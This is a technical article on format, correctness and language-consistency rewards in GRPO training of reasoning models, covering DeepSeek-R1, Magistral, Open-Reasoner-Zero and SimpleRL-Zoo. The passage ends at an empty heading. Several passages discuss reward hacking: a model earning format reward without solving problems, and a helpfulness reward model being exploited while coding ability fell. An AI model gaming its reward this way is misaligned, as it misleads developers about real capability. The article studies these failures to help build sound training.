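# Format and Consistency Rewards in GRPO Training of Reasoning Models

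## GRPO and the rewards added to accuracy

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers use to train language models to reason at length before answering. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests.

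A reward for correct answers measures only correctness. The reasoning may still switch from English to Chinese halfway through, or run on without marking the answer. Many developers therefore add rewards for format or some kind of consistency. These may improve the reasoning or only tidy the output, and the way GRPO turns rewards into updates makes it easy to confuse the two.

### One training step

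A step starts with a question. The model samples a group of responses to it: 64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's later report on its reasoning models. The scoring rule gives each response a reward. GRPO then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

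Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ in a group of $G$. Suppose one of four responses is correct and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct response and lowers the probability of every token in the others. All tokens in a response have the same advantage, whether they are part of the decisive algebra step or just a closing bracket.

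Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method from which GRPO derives, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean instead and saves the memory. The full objective, which training maximizes, is:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\right]$$

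The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled the response, and $L_i$ is the response's length in tokens. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from pushing the ratio outside a band around 1, which limits how far one batch can change the model. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

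Current recipes often change these parts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open implementation, omits the KL penalty by default and lets the user turn off division by the standard deviation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated, describes two more recipes without the penalty, used for the open model OLMo 3 and Mistral AI's Magistral. Dividing by $L_i$ also biases response length, and several later versions of the loss replace that factor.

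When every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This can happen often. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on a few GPUs, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that made eight attempts at each hard competition problem. In about 70% of the steps, the reward was 0 and the update was empty. Verma planned to stop the run before noticing that the remaining steps had a mean reward of 0.48. OLMo 3 and Magistral discard groups with identical rewards.

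### Accuracy, format and consistency

A model receives an accuracy reward when its final answer matches the reference answer or passes the tests. It receives a format reward when its output follows a structural rule, whatever the content. In DeepSeek-R1, the model must put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. Some recipes split the format reward into smaller rewards. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists five for grade-school word problems, including 0.5 for having all the required tags and 0.1 for a non-empty reasoning block.

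"Consistency" has several meanings in this literature. One is language consistency, which means that the reasoning stays in the target language. DeepSeek-R1 measures it as the share of words in the reasoning that are in that language, while Magistral uses a classifier to check whether the reasoning is in the language of the user's prompt.

Reasoning-answer consistency means that the final answer is the one the written reasoning supports. A response that derives 15 but gives 12 as its answer is inconsistent, yet it still receives the full accuracy reward if 12 is correct.

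A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every response with the group's most common answer and 0 to the rest, so training needs no reference answer. However, it can reinforce a wrong answer if that answer is the most common. In an example from *TRUER* (2026), 18 of 32 responses share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and four are wrong in other ways. Each response in the wrong majority gets an advantage of +0.88 and each correct response gets −1.13, so the update moves the model away from the right answer.

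### Adding rewards together

The simplest way to use several rewards is to sum them. DeepSeek-R1 adds accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and Hugging Face's trainer takes a weighted sum of the reward functions the user supplies. Each component adds its points independently of the others, but its effect on training depends on how much it varies within the group. The table shows groups of four responses, in which each response receives 1 point for a correct answer and, except in the third row, 1 point for correct tags.

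| Group | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, all with tags | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, two with tags | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, two with tags, format worth 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| All wrong, all with tags | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

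When all four responses have their tags, the format point raises every total and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels and the advantages are the same as with accuracy alone. Once a model formats its responses reliably, an additive format reward has almost no further influence, although the total on the training dashboard is one point higher.

When all four answers are wrong and only two responses have tags, accuracy is constant, so the training signal comes entirely from format. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for correct and incorrect answers in the top row. Cutting the format reward to 0.1 does not change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the division cancels the weight. The weight does matter in groups where both accuracy and format vary, and in recipes that skip the division, where the advantages in the third row would be +0.05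 and −0.05. A filter that discards only groups with identical rewards will keep an all-wrong group with uneven formatting.

Verma describes how a model that cannot yet solve the problems can still learn the tags, so the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays at zero, and the rising total looks like progress. According to Verma, practitioners on community forums report this failure more than any other and often mistake it for a bug. Large additional rewards make the problem worse. In GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models, a correct answer to a word problem earns 2.0 and the five format rewards add up to 1.7, so a wrong answer in perfect format earns 1.7 out of a possible 3.7. Adding the rewards together can also hide which ones the model earned, since a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with them may get the same total. A later method, GDPO, tries to fix this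 loss of information.

### Gates and caps

To fix this, Verma multiplies the components instead of adding them. This produces a gated reward, which grants a component only when another condition holds. A wrong answer now scores zero with or without tags, so the model can no longer earn reward for formatting alone. But the all-wrong groups in the table now produce no update, so the model gets no learning signal from questions it cannot yet solve, and the format reward was originally meant to provide that signal early in training.

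A gate can also make the main reward conditional on format while still rewarding format separately. In *Dr. Free* (2026), a method that trains a model to write questions for search agents, a question-answer pair earns the main reward only if it has the maximum format score and passes a check against the evidence. The format score still adds its own reward, with a weight of 0.2 that keeps the raw amount small. But if every pair in a group misses the main reward, the standard GRPO advantage would scale the effect of format back up to full strength, as in the table's third row.

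*TEMPO* (2026), a method for backtesting with language models, penalizes bad format directly in the advantages. When a group has at least two readable responses, an unreadable one gets an advantage 1 below the lowest readable one, but the penalty is capped at five times the largest positive advantage. If the readable responses have advantages of +0.1 and −0.1, the cap reduces the penalty from −1.1 to −0.5. Without the cap, format would account for most of the update whenever the readable responses scored nearly alike. The method drops groups with no readable response.

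Elaborate rules can also do harm. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested format rewards on mathematical reasoning with varied prompts and often got its best results with a simple additive reward, while conditional rules could lower reasoning accuracy. The worst example was a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer. It was meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, but it caused early collapse. This is stronger evidence against overly strict rules than against gates, and Verma's evidence for gates comes from one practitioner's runs, so neither source settles how to combine the rewards.

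### The format reward inside the accuracy reward

Training without a format reward still teaches format, because the program that checks an answer must first find it, and an answer it cannot find scores zero. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025), on a small model for video questions, states explicitly that a format error that prevents extraction scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose all four responses in a group reach the correct answer, but only two put it in the box (a LaTeX command for framing a result) that the program checks. The accuracy rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then lowers the probability of the other two correct solutions only because their answers weren't in the box.

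Xiaomi's researchers deliberately left out format and length rewards when they trained the model in *MiMo* (2025), but they still observed that the first training steps mainly adapted the model to the answer extraction function (recounted in Lyu, 2026, *Same Answer, New Box*). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, MiMo's base model (after pretraining alone) scored 37.4%, and the version trained directly from it with reinforcement learning scored 93.6%. The base model scored nearly as well on AIME 2024, a much harder contest, at 32.9%, which raises the suspicion that the grader was missing many of its MATH-500 answers.

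A more lenient parser weakens this hidden reward but introduces other errors. Verma warns that a parser that falls back on the last number in the text nearly always finds one, which may be an intermediate result. In one of Verma's evaluations, a 512-token limit cut responses off before they reached the boxed answer, and the fallback picked up numbers from the middle of the reasoning. After Verma turned off the model's long reasoning mode, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and its starting point 89.5%, a difference Verma treats as noise. Verma recommends reading only the boxed answer and comparing answers by value, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. During training, however, accepting only boxed answers also makes the hidden format reward strongest.

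### What a higher score can mean

When a score rises after training with any of these rewards, the model may be reasoning better, the grader may be parsing answers it used to miss, or the responses may have changed length. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics-olympiad problems, better parsing alone raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 on the same outputs.

Scoring the same responses both strictly and leniently separates much of the gain in format from the gain in correct answers. Du, Tang and colleagues did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) for a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Strict accuracy, which requires the trained answer wrapper, rose from 0.050 to 0.175. The share of responses with the wrapper rose from 0.092 to 0.533, while lenient accuracy, which ignores format, changed much less. When they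 restarted from the apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and strict accuracy also reached 0.408. Most of the early gain came from format, and a modest gain in correct answers followed.

The share of the measured gain that comes from format varies a good deal between models. Lyu compared released models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests from other fields. One 7-billion-parameter pair showed a gain of 30.6 points on science questions when the parser read only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when it also read answers stated in the text. Across four such pairs, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The figure was 2.1% for a 32-billion-parameter pair from a different recipe, whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when prompted to. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential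 Privacy* (2026) reports a mixed case on 4,499 mathematics problems. The 668 problems for which the base model had boxed no answer contributed 2.75 points to the measured gain under strict scoring, and 1.49 points when a fallback rule also read unboxed answers.

A gain in accuracy can come from solving new problems or from solving familiar ones more reliably. Du and colleagues took 29 word problems that another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. It rose from 0.235 with one sample to 1.00 with 64, so the original model could already solve all 29 problems, and training made it do so more reliably.

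The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer responses give a model room to check its work and try again. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any worked examples, responses grew steadily longer as accuracy rose. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped. Format rules can also affect length. In TinyLLaVA-Video-R1, up to half of the format reward is given for longer output, and a rule about how a response must end can teach a model to stop early.

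## DeepSeek-R1: rewards for thinking tags and for a single language

Much of the later work on format and consistency rewards builds on two models that DeepSeek released in January 2025, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for using thinking tags. The model's reasoning often mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when it trained R1.

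### The R1-Zero recipe

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by zero RL, meaning that reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. A base model only continues the text it receives, so the researchers placed each question in a template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons inside one pair of tags and then answers inside another. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers left out advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to reflect, so that they could observe what the model learned without it.

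Fixed rules determined the accuracy reward. In mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box. A correct answer earned 1 and any other answer 0, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's later Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The 26,000 mathematics questions included no proofs, because a program cannot easily check a proof.

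R1-Zero's format reward covered only the thinking tags. The model also had an incentive to put its final answer in a box, because the accuracy reward depended on it.

DeepSeek weights the two rewards equally, but the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* does not give the weights. Some secondary accounts give the format reward a weight of 0.1, a figure that does not come from that version.

The researchers decided against training a second neural network to judge R1-Zero's responses because a model under large-scale reinforcement learning may exploit flaws in such a judge (reward hacking). Retraining the judge would also take computing power and complicate the process. The researchers had further objections to networks that score each step of the reasoning, since it is hard to define a step in general and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

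The Nature supplement gives an example of reward hacking with a reward model trained to judge helpfulness. Over about 700 training steps, the helpfulness scores rose while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. A rule that checks for tags is much harder to exploit, although a model can satisfy it without reasoning any better.

### Large gains, but no test of the format reward

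During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 samples. DeepSeek published no run without the format reward, so it is unclear from these figures whether the tags helped. Other groups later trained models without a format reward (Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo) or repeated the experiment with a trillion-parameter model (Ring-Zero).

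The starting score of 15.6% may also understate the base model's ability if the grader failed to find some of its correct answers, as happened with MiMo's base model on MATH-500. DeepSeek's breakdown by difficulty gives some reason to think that missed answers account for a small part of the gain. On the easiest three of the five levels in the MATH dataset, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it climbed from about 55% to 90% during training. If missed answers had been the main problem, the gain should have come early and at every level. This evidence is not conclusive, because responses to hard problems are longer and more likely to run into the length limit before they reach an answer.

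The gains also don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability to reason. DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned from those models indirectly. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature article, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method works only if the base model already guesses right some of the time.

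Kambhampati also objects to treating the text between the tags as a record of how the model found its answer. Training rewards every token in a correct response, including those in dead ends and digressions. The format reward labels this text as thinking whether or not the answer depended on it, so readers may well assume that it did.

### Language mixing and the reward against it

R1-Zero's responses could switch languages partway through the reasoning. The Nature supplement suggests this happened because most of the base model's training data was in Chinese and English. Neither of R1-Zero's rewards depended on language, so a correct solution that mixed the two languages received the same reward as one written entirely in English.

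The language consistency reward, added during reinforcement learning, is only one reason R1 is easier to read than R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. To produce these, they collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, removed those that mixed languages, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, translate the reasoning into the language of the question. After reinforcement learning, they collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of fine-tuning and again removed those with mixed languages.

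DeepSeek adds the language consistency reward directly to accuracy:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + \frac{\text{target-language words in the reasoning}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

How strongly this reward discourages language mixing depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct, three are entirely in English, and the fourth is 95% English with a few Chinese words. The totals are 2, 2, 2 and 1.95. GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. The fourth response is penalized as much as a wrong answer would be in a group with three right ones.

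When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, correctness has the larger effect on the advantages. Suppose two of four responses are correct, and all are entirely in English except one correct response that is 90% English. That response still has an advantage of +0.89, compared with +1.10 for the other correct one. The language reward therefore has its strongest effect on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

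### DeepSeek's test of the language reward

DeepSeek tested the language consistency reward on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples. DeepSeek trained it with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The Nature supplement plots language consistency, accuracy on AIME, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

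Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable throughout training with it. The two runs had comparable accuracy on AIME, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward.

The scales of the plots make the differences look larger than they are. The consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, at least 86% of the words seem to have stayed in the target language. The LiveCodeBench axis covers only 12 percentage points, from 38% to 50%, and the AIME axis covers 17.5. One year's AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a visible change in that curve can come from a single problem. DeepSeek describes the loss on LiveCodeBench as slight but gives no number. Each condition also has only one curve, so we can't tell whether repeating the experiment would show the same gap.

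This result is milder than many readers inferred from the original report. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* mentioned a slight loss of performance without naming a benchmark, and later researchers cited this as a sign that mixing languages helps a model reason. The supplement reports a loss only in programming. That result comes from a model about a hundredth the size of R1 that had already been trained on worked examples, so the loss for R1 itself remains unknown.

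DeepSeek kept the single-language reward because people prefer reasoning they can read, and accepted a small loss in accuracy to do so. The researchers do not present the reward as a way to improve reasoning. They give a similar motive for the earlier fine-tuning, which they say was mainly for the product and its users.

### Magistral's smaller reward

Mistral AI ran into the same problem a few months later. In early experiments without a language constraint, its models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in a single response. The company's report, *Magistral* (2025), sets out a reward with four parts:

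| Part | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One pair of thinking tags, opening at the start of the response, and a boxed answer or a code block | 0.1 |
| Correctness | The answer matches the reference, or the code passes all the tests | 0.9 |
| Language | The problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language | 0.1 |
| Length | The response comes close to the maximum length or exceeds it | 0 to −0.1 |

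A response that fails the format condition scores 0 and the program does not grade it any further, so even a correct answer scores 0 if its tags are missing.

Mistral's language reward is all-or-nothing. The program removes formulas and code, then runs a language classifier on the problem, the reasoning and the answer separately. An occasional foreign word probably won't change the classifier's output, whereas DeepSeek's reward falls slightly with each one. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and instructed the model in the prompt to write in the user's language. The trained model could also reason in other languages.

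Mistral's version of GRPO also keeps the effect of the language reward small, because it does not divide by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are wrong but well formatted, and two are in the right language, the advantages are ±0.05. If two of the four answers are correct and all are in the right language, the advantages are ±0.45. Mistral later rescales the advantages across a batch, which does not change the ratio between them.

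According to *Magistral*, these changes were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing while maintaining its performance on reasoning tasks. The report has no comparison with and without the language reward to support the claim about reasoning performance. Its ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method at a time, cover topics such as batch size and the choice of training problems.

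The Magistral paper gives scores on translated versions of AIME 2024, with the model reasoning entirely in the language of the question. The model scored 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 68.5% in French and 63.7% in Chinese, with German, Italian and Russian in between. The gaps of 4.3 to 9.9 points correspond to one to three problems. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may be responsible, but the model it started from showed a roughly similar drop. The gap may therefore come from weaker skills in those languages, which the reward exposed by keeping the model from reasoning in English.

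### Does mixing languages help?

If mixing languages helps a model find correct answers, a reward against it should reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mixing Chinese and English has this benefit. On Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, switched languages in 8.8% of its responses. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with rewards for correct answers, did so in 77.4%. With English prompts, QwQ switched in only 0.6% of its responses, so nearly all of its switching was from Chinese to English.

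Their explanation follows from how GRPO works. In checkpoints of a smaller model, mixed-language responses were more often correct than the others in their group, so they had higher advantages and training made mixing more common. Li and colleagues call this account preliminary because the large models they compared also differed in other stages of training.

Some of the language switches are clearly useful. When QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned in Chinese, it often switched to English for technical terms, and an English word such as "undefined" takes one token while its Chinese equivalents take two. At other times, the model changed language entirely when it was stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

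To test whether language mixing caused the higher accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by a statistically significant 5.6 percentage points, but accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam rose. The researchers attribute this rise to the model being better at these problems in Chinese, though it tends to switch to English anyway.

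They then trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, and used it to allow or block switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the exam questions. Both gains varied widely across the five random splits of the data.

The loss of 5.6 points probably overstates how much a language consistency reward hurts performance. Blocking words interferes with a model that has already learned to rely on them, and Li and colleagues note that the restriction itself may reduce performance. A model that earns the reward throughout training has thousands of steps to learn to reason well in one language. DeepSeek's ablation is consistent with this, since accuracy on AIME hardly changed, although it used a different model.

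Li and colleagues also found a switch in 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese prompts and in only 10.9% of R1-Zero's, the reverse of what DeepSeek had described. They suggest the discrepancy may arise because they always took the model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled. Measured by the share of tokens in the other language, however, R1 mixed less than R1-Zero (0.38% against 0.82%), so its switches were more frequent but brief. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the target language, so a model can borrow single English terms and lose almost none of the reward.

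Which language a model reasons in may matter more than whether it mixes languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied 15 languages and found that mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and that it increased with task difficulty. They then restricted three distilled versions of R1 to particular scripts when reasoning about logic puzzles. Reasoning in Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For Hindi questions, switching to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Reasoning in the question's own script gave the worst results, and allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one.

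These models did well in a single language, as long as they knew it well. Rewarding such a model for reasoning in Hindi could substantially lower its performance. Rewarding it for reasoning in English might not lower performance at all, but a Hindi speaker might be unable to read the reasoning. Wang and colleagues also cite Logic-RL, an earlier experiment on logic puzzles in which responses that didn't mix languages were more accurate. That result is hard to reconcile with a general benefit from mixing.

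### Several languages during training

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the language between the responses in a group. The model wrote five responses to each question. For four of them, the prompt named a randomly chosen language, and for the fifth the model could use any language. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for format, with no reward for language. To earn the format reward, a response needed a marked reasoning section of at least 100 characters and an answer in a fixed position.

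With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method averaged 75.9% on MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems in English and ten other languages, compared with 73.0% for GRPO with all responses in English. On the English problems alone, the scores were 94.0% and 90.4%, a difference of nine problems out of 250. Language variety seems to have helped the model find better solutions, but the effect depended on the model's size. When the researchers did not specify a language for any of the five responses, the average fell to 70.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, while a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than with the full method.

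Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the format reward, a kind of test that DeepSeek did not publish. The average on MGSM fell from 75.9% to 71.7% for the larger model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for the smaller one. Without the reward, the models skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially in languages such as Thai and Swahili.

This is evidence that a format reward can be useful, but it does not directly apply to R1-Zero. The rule included a minimum length, so it rewarded writing out some reasoning as well as labeling it. The program that scored the test also had to extract the answer from the text, so part of the loss in score may come from answers it could not extract.

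When the prompt left the language open, the model initially answered Thai questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% of the time. By the third pass through the training data, it answered 99.7% of them in English. The same shift occurred with Bengali questions. Training with only accuracy and format rewards had produced a model that used one language almost entirely, though seldom the user's. A language consistency reward therefore has to specify a target language, since rewarding the use of any single language would have corrected little here.

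### Language rewards in 2026

Research projects in 2026 still use both kinds of reward. *ReasonXL* (2026) trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French. A classifier scores the language of the reasoning and of the remaining text, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The combined score has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward. The format reward adds small amounts for separate elements, such as 0.1 for the opening thinking tag.

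*R3S* (2026) uses a much stricter gated reward when the model has to reason in a target language. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 only if the format is right, the reasoning and the answer are both in the target language, and the text does not degenerate into repetition. A wrong answer that meets all these conditions gets 0.1, and everything else gets 0.

The table compares this rule with DeepSeek's and Mistral's, for responses that are well formatted, not repetitive and within the length limit. For DeepSeek, the table includes only the accuracy and language rewards, and "other language" means that none of the reasoning is in the target language.

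| Recipe | Correct, target language | Correct, other language | Incorrect, target language | Incorrect, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *R3S* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under Mistral's rule, a correct answer in the wrong language loses less than a tenth of its reward. Under DeepSeek's, it earns the same reward as an incorrect answer in the right language, although this case will rarely arise for a model that starts out with nearly all its words in the target language. Under the rule in *R3S*, the incorrect answer earns more. A model that reasons much better in English than in the target language would then earn nothing for many correct solutions, at least until it learned to produce them in the target language.

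## Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo: training without a format reward

DeepSeek never published a run of R1-Zero without its format reward. In 2025, two other groups trained base models by rewarding only correct answers, and accuracy rose substantially in both cases. One of the groups also tested a penalty for bad format and found it harmful. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on how well the model already follows the format and on how the grader treats answers that break it.

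### Open-Reasoner-Zero

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and reasoning problems. A program extracts the text between the model's answer tags and gives the response a reward of 1 if that text exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in R1-Zero's training, the model earns nothing extra for putting tags around its reasoning.

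Open-Reasoner-Zero trains models that learn the format without a format reward. It bases its prompt on R1-Zero's, and with this prompt even a base model often produces well-formed responses before RL training. The parser then acts as an implicit format reward, because a correct answer outside the tags earns 0.

Open-Reasoner-Zero used Proximal Policy Optimization instead of GRPO. With its settings, the advantage is the reward minus the estimate from a second model, the critic. If the critic's estimate is 0.6, a correct answer inside the tags (reward 1) has an advantage of +0.4, and the same answer outside them (reward 0) has −0.6. This pushes the model to use the tags about as strongly as GRPO does.

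Hu and colleagues plot the share of correctly formatted responses over the first 100 training steps for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0.4 to 1.0. Both models adopt the format rapidly. The paper does not include this curve for the two smaller models, which would have been a harder test.

Open-Reasoner-Zero leaves out the format reward partly to avoid reward hacking, arguing that a minimal reward leaves the model nothing else to exploit. Verma found reward hacking in a search agent and fixed it by counting the rewards for good behavior only when the agent solved the task. Open-Reasoner-Zero's parser already imposes a similar condition, since the tags earn a reward only if the answer inside them is correct.

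A reward based only on correctness still gives 1 to a long, repetitive response that ends in the correct answer. This is one reason the group preferred a critic, which learned to assign low values to repetitive text, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

The evidence from Hu and colleagues supports their claim that their reward is sufficient, but not their claim that it is optimal. Their largest model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero recipe to the same base model and reported 47.0% and 91.6%, after about ten times as many training steps. The two projects differed in algorithm and data as well as reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. In their ablations, Hu and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the amount of data and the advantage estimator, but never added a format reward.

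Their evaluation also suggests how much a score can depend on the parser. They tested DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from the same base model. It scored 48.3% on AIME 2024, close to the 50.0% its developers reported, but only 16.0% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25%, so the parser probably failed to extract many of this model's answers.

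### SimpleRL-Zoo's penalty for a missing box

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They trained each model with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem and easier problems for the weaker models. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models, for example from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

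Some of this gain may come from answers that the grader could not parse before training, but probably not all. On two sets of competition problems, the trained version of Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model in pass@k, even with k as high as 128. If the base model had been solving the problems and only formatting its answers badly, the grader should usually have been able to parse at least one of 128 attempts.

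Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of a format rule on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared their correctness-only reward with one that gives −1 to any response that breaks the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

With the penalty, Llama's responses quickly grew longer, but its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start and did well at first, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

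According to the researchers, this happens because many base models can't yet follow the format, so the penalty lowers the reward for responses that reach the right answer. The table shows the advantages under three reward rules for a group of four responses: a wrong answer in a box, two correct answers without a box, and a wrong answer without a box. The calculations assume that the grader can read answers outside the box. The last rule gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for format.

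| Response | Correctness only | −1 for a missing box | 0.9 accuracy + 0.1 format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, boxed | −1.00 | +1.73 | −0.88 |
| Correct, not boxed (each of two) | +1.00 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, not boxed | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.11 |

Under the penalty, training makes only the boxed wrong answer more likely. The correct solutions have no box, so they get the same negative advantage as the unboxed wrong answer. Under the small bonus, both correct solutions keep their positive advantages, and the box makes only a slight difference between the two wrong answers.

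Llama's collapse fits this explanation. Responses also grew longer without becoming more accurate when Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on problems that were too hard for it. In both cases the model seldom earned a positive reward, because Mistral rarely found a correct answer and Llama was probably penalized for many of the correct answers it found. The researchers also warn that a collapsing model may repeat itself until it reaches the length limit, so longer responses don't necessarily contain more reasoning.

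Qwen's decline is harder to explain this way, because Qwen already boxed its answers. If every response in a group has a box, the penalty never applies. One possibility, which the researchers did not test, is that the penalty applied mainly to responses cut off at the 8,192-token limit, which usually have no final answer. The correctness-only rule gives such a response 0, the same as a wrong answer, but the format rule gives it −1. The model could then learn to stop reasoning earlier, and might fail to solve some hard problems as a result.

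The prompt may also matter. For Llama and other models that follow instructions poorly, the main experiments used a simple prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a box. In preliminary runs, a more complex prompt that asked for a boxed answer made such models produce irrelevant text and destabilized training. If the penalized Llama run used the complex prompt, the prompt may have contributed to the collapse. If it used the simple one, the model was penalized for breaking a format rule that the prompt did not state.

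### Why a small bonus is different

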